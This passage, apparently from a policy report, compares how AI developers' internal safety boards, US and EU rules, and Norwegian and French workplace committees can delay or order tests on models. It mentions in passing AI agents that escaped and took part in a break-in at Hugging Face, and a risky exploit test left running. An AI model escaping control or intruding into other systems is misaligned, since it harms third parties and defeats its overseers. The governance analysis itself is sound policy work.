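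The trust could have asked questions at its next briefing or requested an outside review of the latest Risk Report. That report covers deployed models, so it would not have covered one that did not exist yet. A reviewer might still have found that the company's security was too weak to protect its next model from theft, which was one of Anthropic's own reasons for waiting. But the training run could have been well under way by the time the review was finished.

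Only the board could have ordered management to wait. It would have been well protected legally, because directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh the interests of people the company affects as well as shareholders' returns. It presumably also knew about the training schedule, since a majority of directors has to sign a prospectus and this one mentioned the delay.

Directors who wanted a delay would have had difficulty finding the votes. When loops described the board in early October, one of the trust's seats had been empty since May, leaving six directors. The trust had chosen three of them, Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The others were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay and the other three to proceed, the chief executive would have broken the tie under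 the certificate of incorporation then in force, unless he had a conflict of interest.

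## Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and others: what twelve frameworks say

Most AI developers publish less than OpenAI and Anthropic about who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Meta assigns the decision to two executive roles, and the South Korean internet company Naver assigns it to its board of directors. Google DeepMind refers only to an "appropriate governance function". A study of twelve companies' safety frameworks found that nine had written down little or nothing about how their directors oversee AI risk.

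### How the study worked

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the twelve companies that had kept a promise made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Naver, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic and the Emirati company G42. The researchers worked for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk.

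The researchers used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, one of which is governance. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% if it covered the point moderately but left important gaps, and 100% if its text was exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

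Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The researchers set an aspirational standard and accept that a young industry would fall short of it. The industry's youth is a weaker excuse for low governance scores, because companies can borrow practices from banks and nuclear operators. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best rule any of the twelve had adopted on each point would have scored 75%.

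Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they make a go/no-go decision. But seven scored 10% or less for giving anyone the job of challenging management, and seven scored zero for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for oversight by a board-level risk committee, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI's management makes decisions and its directors can step in, whereas Naver's directors make the final decision. Anthropic lost marks because its policy did not designate a risk committee, although it gave directors reports and a vote on policy changes.

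G42 was the only company with a clearly described risk committee at management level. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. The board receives capability test results at least every six months. G42's governance score of 38% was second only to Anthropic's 49%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so the high score partly reflects SaferAI's own advice.

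The study measures what companies have published, not what they do. A company with a short document scores badly even if its reviewers are careful, and a company can score well on detailed promises that it breaks. The researchers give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's testing, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. They also did not judge the quality of the processes, so a committee of poorly qualified people could earn the same score as an excellent one.

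Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver have all since replaced the texts that the researchers scored.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed reviewers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now in version 3.1, dated 17 April. The company tests each new frontier model against Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and against some lower Tracked Capability Levels. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company can release it only after the "appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable. High-risk internal uses need the same approval if the model reaches a level related to speeding up AI research or escaping human control.

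This is in effect a power to delay, and whoever holds it could use it to get a test done, much as OpenAI's committee can. But Google DeepMind does not disclose who holds it, whether they are executives or independent of the launch, or whether anyone can overrule them. The same people can also let a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, go ahead without the full capability assessment. Microsoft's trial in India might have qualified for such an exemption, but someone would have had to grant it.

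Whether a model needs approval also depends on its test scores. Google DeepMind treats a model that has reached none of its levels as acceptable for release, so the coding model in the earlier example could launch on Friday without the governance function's approval. Reaching a lower "alert threshold" serves as an early warning and leads to a closer analysis, with outside experts if needed. That analysis might include the three-week test, but nobody has a stated right to require it.

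At least once a year, Google DeepMind assesses whether its framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. The company does not say whether these bodies approve changes to the framework or only comment on them. The wording suggests they only comment, because it is the governance function that "determines" whether a risk is acceptable, while the corporate bodies review. If so, the function that reviews individual releases has more formal power than the bodies that review the framework.

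Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, named the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The company removed all three names that September, and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score. Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph governance section, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but doesn't describe them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review that welcomed the update overall, called the section "thin". In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body was responsible. The institute urged the company to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer.

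### Meta's two executives

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the company's new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April. The framework keeps the "centralized review process" that Meta relied on in the previous version, but also identifies who decides. After staff have assessed the risk that remains with safeguards in place, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can request further testing, require more safeguards, or approve the model.

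This is the clearest power to require tests at any of the five companies, but it belongs to two executives rather than a board. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, whose approval Meta requires for a deployment. If the director wanted more testing and the Chief AI Officer wanted to launch, the Chief AI Officer would most likely prevail. A multidisciplinary team reviews the risk assessment "as needed", but Meta does not list the team's members or give them a vote.

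Meta's board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance". Meta does not describe any role for the directors in decisions about particular models, or any way to appeal to them. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. All reports will go to an internal governance team, and to the Chief AI Officer and the director, whose decisions they are most likely to concern.

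In other respects the new text is considerably better. Meta requires the Chief AI Officer to give the director enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk assessment, and a right to request tests is of little use without these resources. Meta will also run a preliminary safety assessment before it tries out a model on a limited share of its users, if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than the models it has tried out before. A rule like this would have required Microsoft to assess the early GPT-4 before putting it into Bing in India.

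### Microsoft and xAI

Besides the board it shared with OpenAI, Microsoft has its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it revised in February 2026. OpenAI issued an unrelated document with the same title that May. Microsoft relies on fixed triggers for testing. Its most advanced models take a set of general benchmarks during and after pretraining, after later training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment. If that assessment places it at high or critical risk, Microsoft must reduce the risk before deployment, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot.

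With triggers like these, nobody has to request the routine tests, so no executive can refuse them. The triggers are less help to someone who wants an unusual test. But Microsoft lets internal experts who are independent of the team developing the model decide whether to involve outside evaluators, which gives some control over testing to people who don't have a launch date to meet.

On who approves a release, Stelling and colleagues found that the previous version of Microsoft's framework delegated authority over these risks to designated senior executives. It scored highest of the twelve for making clear who was responsible. It also scored highest for internal audit, though only 50%, and an audit done after a release would not delay it. That version mentioned a Chief Responsible AI Officer without clearly defining the job.

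xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX, has changed its framework repeatedly. In the August 2025 version, xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, which cost it marks in the study. xAI (2025) revised the text again in December to comply with a new Californian law. The current version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, is firmer. Evaluations are a precondition for public release, and the company will proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable.

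xAI's rules for accepting risk do not name a person or committee who decides that a risk is acceptable. The company assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but that is a separate job from approving a release. The rules say xAI "may" carry out another round of risk assessment, but not who decides whether to do so.

### Naver's board of directors

Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine and builds the HyperCLOVA X language models. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) replaced its 2024 framework on 7 July. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that the company was extending its scrutiny from models to the services built on them.

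The new framework has three layers. Teams that run services carry out the safety work. The Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer's organisation supports and manages that work through a risk management working group and an AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026. The board of directors, or its risk management committee, is the "final decision-making body" on the safety matters the framework covers.

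On paper, Naver's directors have the strongest position at any of the five companies because they make the final decision and do not have to reverse one that management has already made. Naver does not list ordering tests among their powers, but they could presumably get a test done by withholding approval.

However, the directors can decide only the cases that reach them. Naver's earlier framework (NAVER, 2024) let the risk management working group decide which issues to raise with the board. Version 2.0 keeps the group but does not specify who refers cases to the directors or when a referral is compulsory. If the group still chooses, Naver has much the same weakness as the Deployment Safety Board. The working group and the AI Safety Center both belong to the organisation of Yoo Bong-seok. Yoo, previously Naver's head of policy and risk management, was appointed Chief Corporate Responsibility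 Officer from February 2026 (The Korea Times, *Naver accelerates AI strategy as it eyes record earnings*, 2026). Naver says the centre keeps its independence, but does not give it power to stop a launch.

The revision also removed some firm rules. In 2024 Naver committed to withholding general-purpose systems that needed more safeguards until those were in place, and to not deploying the riskiest special-purpose systems at all. It also aimed to test frontier models every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. This schedule scored 90% in the study for testing frequency. Version 2.0 omits both the instruction to withhold systems and the testing schedule. Services with a high impact in sensitive fields now get an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. Naver still determines whether a service meets its safety standards, but it no longer states what happens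 if one fails. The directors can probably still block such a service, but no published rule requires them to.

Naver's framework only puts the committee's name in brackets after the board's, so it is also unclear whether the committee can decide alone and whether the full board can override it. The framework does not list the committee's members. Digital Today reported that from March 2026 the board would have four outside directors and three inside directors, so outsiders would hold a majority if the full board voted.

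### What the gaps may mean

| Company and date of framework | Who decides on a release | Power over tests and delay | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Unnamed "governance function", if the model has reached a set level | Release waits for its approval; no stated right to order tests | Not published |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Either can request tests or require safeguards | Apparently the Chief AI Officer |
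| Microsoft, February 2026 | Senior executives, under the previous version | Tests at fixed points; a pause if Microsoft cannot reduce a risk | Probably the same executives |
| xAI, June 2026 | Not named in the rules on accepting risk | Evaluations must come before public release | Not named in those rules |
| Naver, July 2026 | Board of directors or its risk management committee | No stated right to order tests; can presumably withhold approval | The same body |

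A company may have governance bodies that its framework does not mention. Google DeepMind's three councils may all still meet, and one of them may well be the "appropriate governance function". Anthropic's 25% reflected a policy that designated no board committee on risk, but by the time of its share listing in 2026 its board had a safety and risk committee. Anthropic may have created the committee after the study, or may already have had it without mentioning it in the policy.

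A committee can also have influence that no document shows. If a chief executive is reluctant to launch over the objections of a few respected researchers, product teams will learn to settle those objections early, and the researchers will rarely need formal power. Companies also have a legal reason to publish less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might strike out a detailed promise even if the company intends to keep it.

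But informal influence can disappear when the chief executive changes, and outsiders have little evidence of how much exists at these companies. Much of what they know about OpenAI's safety reviews came from sworn testimony and leaked documents, and little comparable seems to have emerged about Google DeepMind or Meta. The larger number of publicly known failures at OpenAI therefore doesn't show that its safety bodies are weaker.

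Publishing a procedure also lets critics point out its flaws. The Future of Life Institute could ask OpenAI to end management's power to override the Safety Advisory Group because OpenAI had disclosed that power. The institute first had to ask Google DeepMind who was in charge. Google DeepMind could answer in two sentences, by naming the body that accepts the risk and stating who, if anyone, can overrule it, without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

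## What laws and public pledges require of an internal safety board

Google DeepMind probably breaks no law by leaving its "governance function" unnamed. Under state laws in the US, large AI developers must describe how they govern safety and then follow that description, but none of these laws appears to require an internal safety board with particular powers. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that each would have an independent committee of directors to oversee its safety controls. The promise is voluntary and gives the committee no stated power to stop a release.

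### The White House accord

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

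The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
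3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of directors oversees the people doing all this.

The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and it must "ensure any issues identified are remediated". The committee could argue that it cannot ensure this without the power to hold back a model. Management could reply that the committee only has to keep asking until somebody fixes the problem. The accord does not settle this question.

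An "issue" here mainly means a control that does not work. In the earlier example, the coding model scored just below the threshold and nothing had malfunctioned, so the request for a three-week test would probably fall outside the committee's task. The accord would have been more useful before the Hugging Face break-in. Its first layer applies during training and covers models that enter other systems, so the committee should have received reports on the agents' earlier escapes.

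Outlook India explains that the accord creates no penalty for companies that ignore it and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also lets each company choose its auditor and testing methods, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The four layers do not define "independent".

When Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' published frameworks, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had written little or nothing about a board-level risk committee. That is hard to reconcile with the newsletter AI Central's dismissal of the accord as a list of things every signatory already does. If those four companies set up working committees, their directors will have a clearer role than before.

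### Deadlines for December and January

In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

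The accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the directors' committee is the softest, since the companies only "will aim to have" one meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

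The committee may first meet a month after management has picked the auditor, which is awkward. In American financial auditing, the audit committee of a listed company appoints the auditor, so that managers do not choose who checks their accounts. A safety committee that met in December could have appointed the auditor too. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan points out.

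The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. They could use those meetings to agree on what a directors' committee must be able to do, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns. Separately, Trump has suggested a ten-person board to oversee AI safety nationally, but has not defined its membership or powers.

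### California, New York and Illinois

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics, two of which bear on internal boards. The company must describe how it reviews test results and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the "internal governance practices" it uses to make sure staff follow the framework.

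The law does not require a board or specify who should review a model or what the reviewers may do. A company could comply by writing down that its chief executive decides alone after reading a memo.

The duty to comply has more effect, because California's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its published procedure for up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI released a new frontier model without sending the test results to its Safety Advisory Group, it would breach its Preparedness Framework and probably SB 53. If the group saw the results and asked for three more weeks, and the chief executive refused, OpenAI would breach neither, because the framework allows the refusal. SB 53 therefore protects a safety board's place in the procedure but doesn't add to its powers.

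A company can also change the procedure, and it has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification. It could remove a clause requiring its safety board's consent, launch a model the next day and explain the change a month later. It would still have to publish, by the launch date, a report summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework, so an attentive reader might notice that the board's consent was missing.

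SB 53 also gives the White House accord a little legal force. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could face a penalty in California if it announced in February that its directors had reviewed its safety controls when they had not met. If a company included the committee in its published framework, it would also have to follow that part of the framework, at least until it changed the text.

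New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it closer to SB 53. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), a framework under the act must cover the "internal governance practices" that support its implementation. This again appears to be a duty to describe those practices. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking, which may let the state add detail later without a new statute.

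Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is broadly similar but also requires an independent audit every year from 2028. Law firms' accounts of it emphasise the audits rather than any internal board. An annual audit would come too late to affect a disputed launch that is days away, but it could reveal that the company had left its safety board out of several decisions. Outsiders would otherwise learn this only from a leak or a court case.

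The value of such audits depends on who carries them out. California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must register from 2029 and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. The White House accord has no comparable rules.

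### The EU code of practice

The European Union comes closer to expecting developers to have an internal safety body. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised but voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

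Signatories to that chapter must define who is responsible for risk at each level of the company. One accepted way is to assign oversight to a committee of directors or another suitable independent body, such as a council. The company also assigns the job of supporting and monitoring risk management to a senior executive, who may not run the research or product work that creates the risk. A chief science officer who also served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would fit this description poorly. Signatories must give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, computing power and information.

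The oversight body has no veto under the code. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it can let management decide whether they are. The penalties are much larger than in California. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Duty to describe internal governance | Duty to have a particular body | Stated power for that body to order tests or delay a model |
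|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Independent committee of directors (voluntary) | None |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Apparently none | None known |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably, given its similarity to the other two | Apparently none | None known |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | A committee or council is one accepted way to comply | None |

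### Staff who raise concerns

If a safety board cannot stop a launch, its members may want to warn someone who can. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would normally qualify. An engineer on an unrelated team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

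Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law's rules for developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

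This section does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed might therefore have got little help from it in a dispute over contacts with outsiders, even if their account is entirely correct.

Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The company must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation, and it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. Directors could learn through this channel about problems that management leaves out of its briefings. But if the company shares reports only quarterly, a concern raised days before a launch may not reach directors until well after it.

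The law gives employees strong protection once a case reaches court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also grant temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal.

No section heading in New York's RAISE Act mentions employees who report risks, but the state's general labour law may still protect them. That law covers reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel.

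### A board member who is overruled

SB 53 covers the kind of job held by a member of a staff review group, but it may not protect a member who is overruled for the disagreement itself. Recommending three more weeks of testing because the evidence is thin is not quite the same as reporting a specific and substantial danger. The member would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had skipped a step in its published framework, or if early results already suggested a serious hazard. If management then declined to reappoint the member, the member could argue that this was retaliation.

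Outside directors are not normally employees, so SB 53 would probably not give Zico Kolter at OpenAI or Vas Narasimhan at Anthropic a claim if they lost a committee seat after voting to delay a model. A director could still write to the attorney general, but without this protection and subject to a duty of confidentiality. The EU directive is broader because it expressly includes members of a company's management and supervisory bodies, even non-executive ones. However, it protects them for reporting breaches of EU law, which would not include being outvoted. It is also uncertain how far the directive would apply to directors of an American company.

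Even if a member wins in court, the release decision is not reversed and the model stays on the market. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are unusual because they protect the committee's own power to halt a release.

### Bills in Congress

No pending federal bill is known to require an internal safety board or to stop management from overriding one. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. Crowell & Moring describe it as including "strong corporate governance" alongside internal risk management and outside evaluation, which could mean anything from naming a responsible executive to setting up a committee of directors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. An internal board overruled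 by management might then hope for the regulator's support, but it would have no more power inside the company.

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. For internal boards, this would probably extend SB 53's duty to describe governance to the whole country. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

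### Whether companies should police themselves

Trump's case for self-policing is mainly about speed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and he does not want regulation to "stifle" the industry while the US leads it. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord's deadlines came about nine weeks after it was signed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect 18 months later. California's SB 53 was faster, going from a first draft to a law in force in about a year.

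Supporters can also point to developers' expertise. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that internal controls with several layers of audit should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. California's legislators accepted part of this argument, since the findings in SB 53 mention the aim to "leverage industry expertise" and the law leaves developers to write their own frameworks. The accord's signatories also argue for flexibility, suggesting that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law as the technology evolves, presumably once they know which ones work. Anthropic's difficulty in applying its own thresholds suggests that a legislature could easily have written the wrong ones into law in 2023.

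Critics reply that a company that polices itself also controls the evidence. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, write that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They note that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after Brockman signed a promise to work with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes the reasons for the dismissals, but either way, the company controls what evaluators learn. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had argued in May that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", in a statement published by Hardin (2026) in *White House working group on AI*.

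AI Central objects that if Congress later turned the accord into law, the six signatories would in effect have written the rules, and smaller developers would have to pay for audits and committees that large companies can easily afford. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the task force, has made a similar complaint about the large developers' safety campaign, according to the newsletter. Lawmakers could reduce this problem with a revenue threshold like California's.

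Self-policing is most plausible where the company itself suffers when a control fails, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. It is much weaker when management wants to launch and the safety board wants to wait, because a launch brings in revenue immediately and other people would bear much of the harm from a mistake. Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

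## Norway and France: workplace committees that can order measurements or appoint an expert

In Norway, a committee of employer and worker representatives can order a company to measure a possible health hazard. A company that finds it cannot comply has to take the matter to a government inspectorate, so neither the chief executive nor the directors can override the committee. No known AI law or pledge gives an internal safety board a similar power. In France, a committee of elected staff can appoint an outside expert, mostly at the employer's expense, and several courts have stopped companies from using AI tools until they had consulted their committees. The rules in both countries protect a company's workers, not the public.

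### Who sits on a Norwegian committee

The *Working Environment Act*, in the English version from Norway's Labour Inspection Authority (Arbeidstilsynet), requires companies that regularly employ at least 30 people to have a working environment committee. In a company with between 10 and 30 employees, either the employer or the employees can demand one. The Authority can require one in a small company if working conditions call for it.

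The employer and the employees have the same number of seats on the committee. The occupational health service, which advises the company on medical and safety questions, has at least one seat but no vote. Arbeidstilsynet's *Regulations concerning Organisation, Management and Employee Participation* set out how each side fills its seats. The employer appoints its members, who must include the head of the company or, in a large company, a senior executive. One employee seat goes to the senior safety representative, who coordinates the representatives that employees elect to look after safety in each part of the workplace. Employees normally elect the other employee members by secret ballot. Members serve for two years.

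The two sides take turns providing the chair, who has the deciding vote in a tie. If they cannot agree on who goes first, they draw lots for the first year, which suggests that they alternate annually.

The committee normally meets four times a year, but any two members can call a meeting and any employee can bring it a problem. It must also consider plans that could matter for the working environment, such as the purchase of new machines. As far as is known, the Deployment Safety Board, which missed the Bing test in India, had no such rules.

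Committee members also have more security than the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whom management appoints for one-year terms. A Norwegian employer cannot remove the elected worker members by declining to reappoint them, and it must ensure that serving on the committee does not reduce their income or worsen their conditions of employment.

### The power to order measurements

Under section 7-2 of the Act, the committee can order the employer to make specific improvements to the working environment if it considers this necessary to protect employees' life or health. It can also order the employer to carry out measurements or examinations to find out whether a health hazard exists.

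The second power, to order a measurement, is easier to use because the committee does not first have to show that anything is wrong. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, a reviewer who only suspects a problem has no stated right to a further test.

The committee must set a deadline for carrying out its decision. The employer carries out the measurements. The Act does not settle who chooses the laboratory and the method, so a careful committee would presumably specify both. After an accident or a case of occupational disease, the committee can have specialists investigate the causes or appoint a commission of inquiry to do so.

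An employer who "finds that he is unable to implement the committee's decision" must submit the matter to the Labour Inspection Authority without undue delay, which then decides. An employer who neither complies nor refers the matter breaks the law. Norway's *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc* (Lovdata, 2005) punishes breaches with a fine or up to a year in prison. In particularly aggravating circumstances the maximum is five years, and courts must give weight to whether the employer let an offence continue despite a committee decision.

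The word "unable" leaves it unclear whether an employer can refer an order it could easily carry out but considers pointless. The English text is an unofficial translation, as Lovdata notes, and the Norwegian text prevails. The Norwegian clause, which University of Oslo (2014) reproduces, applies when the employer does not find that it can carry out the decision. That wording also leaves the first judgement to the employer, so a manager who thought a test too expensive could probably use the clause. A broad reading gains the employer little, though, because the inspectorate still makes the decision.

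In companies without a committee, safety representatives take over many of its tasks, but the Act forbids the ministry to give them the power to order measurements or improvements. The Norwegian legislature was evidently willing to let a body bind management only if management held half the seats.

### Four votes against four

Suppose a furniture factory with 70 employees has a committee of four worker representatives and four management representatives. Several people in the paint shop have had headaches, so the worker members propose that the company measure solvent vapour within 14 days. The managers think the ventilation is fine and do not want to pay a laboratory. The occupational health doctor supports the test but cannot vote.

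The committee must first try to agree, and votes only if it cannot. The four worker members vote for the test and the four employer members vote against it.

If all four worker members vote for the proposal and all four managers vote against it, the chair's casting vote decides. The company must measure the air within 14 days if a worker member is in the chair that year, but does not have to do anything if an employer member is. If one manager sided with the workers, the proposal would pass five to three regardless of who was in the chair.

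If the workers lose the vote, the minutes must still record the minority's opinion as well as the majority's. A safety representative who has warned the employer of a health hazard must notify the inspectorate or the committee if the employer does not act within a reasonable time, so the paint shop's representative could go straight to the inspectorate. The worker members could also propose the test again once they hold the chair, but that could take most of a year, and people would be breathing the vapour in the meantime.

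Now suppose the workers held the chair and won the vote. The managing director calls the laboratory, learns that it has no appointment for six weeks, and refers the order to the Labour Inspection Authority. The authority might confirm the order, accept the later date, or decide that an earlier measurement is sufficient. If it orders the test and the employer refuses, the employer is disobeying a public authority and faces the penalties described above.

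Section 7-2 sets no deadline for the authority's answer, and ordering a measurement does not automatically close the paint shop while the company waits for the inspectorate or the laboratory. The committee might be able to order the shop to stay closed as an improvement to the working environment, but only if it considers the closure necessary to protect life or health, which is harder to argue before anyone has measured the air.

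Under Norway's measurement rule alone, the coding model in the earlier example could still launch on Friday, before the three-week test finished. That would be more serious than waiting for results in a paint shop, where the company can improve the ventilation once they arrive.

### Halting work

Norwegian law gives safety representatives, rather than the committee, a separate power to stop work. A representative who considers that employees' life or health is in immediate danger can halt the work if the danger cannot be averted any other way. The halt lasts until the inspectorate has decided whether work may continue, and it must go no further than the representative considers necessary. The representative must report the halt and the reason for it to the employer without delay.

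The employer cannot restart the work on its own authority while the inspectorate considers the case. The representative is not liable for any loss the halt causes, and few people would risk stopping a production line on their own judgement without that protection.

In Norway, a single person can therefore stop dangerous work, but ordering a measurement takes a committee decision. This is probably because a halt is temporary and limited to immediate danger, while a disagreement over testing can usually wait for a meeting. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the ExploitGym test continue in June 2026 faced an urgent decision. A rule like Norway's, if it covered danger to other people's computers, would have let one worried colleague stop the test until someone outside the company had looked at it.

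French staff representatives have a slower route. According to *Prérogatives et missions du CSE et de la CSSCT* (2026), a guide from France's occupational safety institute, INRS, a single representative can raise an alert about a serious and imminent danger. The employer must then investigate immediately with that representative. If they disagree about the danger or how to end it, the staff committee meets within 24 hours. If that does not settle the disagreement, the employer must call in the labour inspector. Meanwhile, individual workers can withdraw from work that they reasonably believe puts them in such danger.

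### France's right to an outside expert

In France, companies with at least 11 employees must have a comité social et économique (CSE), made up of elected staff members and the employer, who chairs it. Only CSEs in companies with at least 50 employees have the right to give opinions on company plans and to appoint the experts described here.

French Business Law's *Article L2315-94 of the French Labour Code* lists when the committee may call in a certified expert. These cases include a serious, identified and present risk in the workplace, whether or not an accident has revealed it, and the introduction of new technology or a major project that changes health and safety or working conditions. A majority of the members present decides, and the employer cannot vote. This avoids the problem in Norway, where the outcome of a tied vote depends on who is in the chair.

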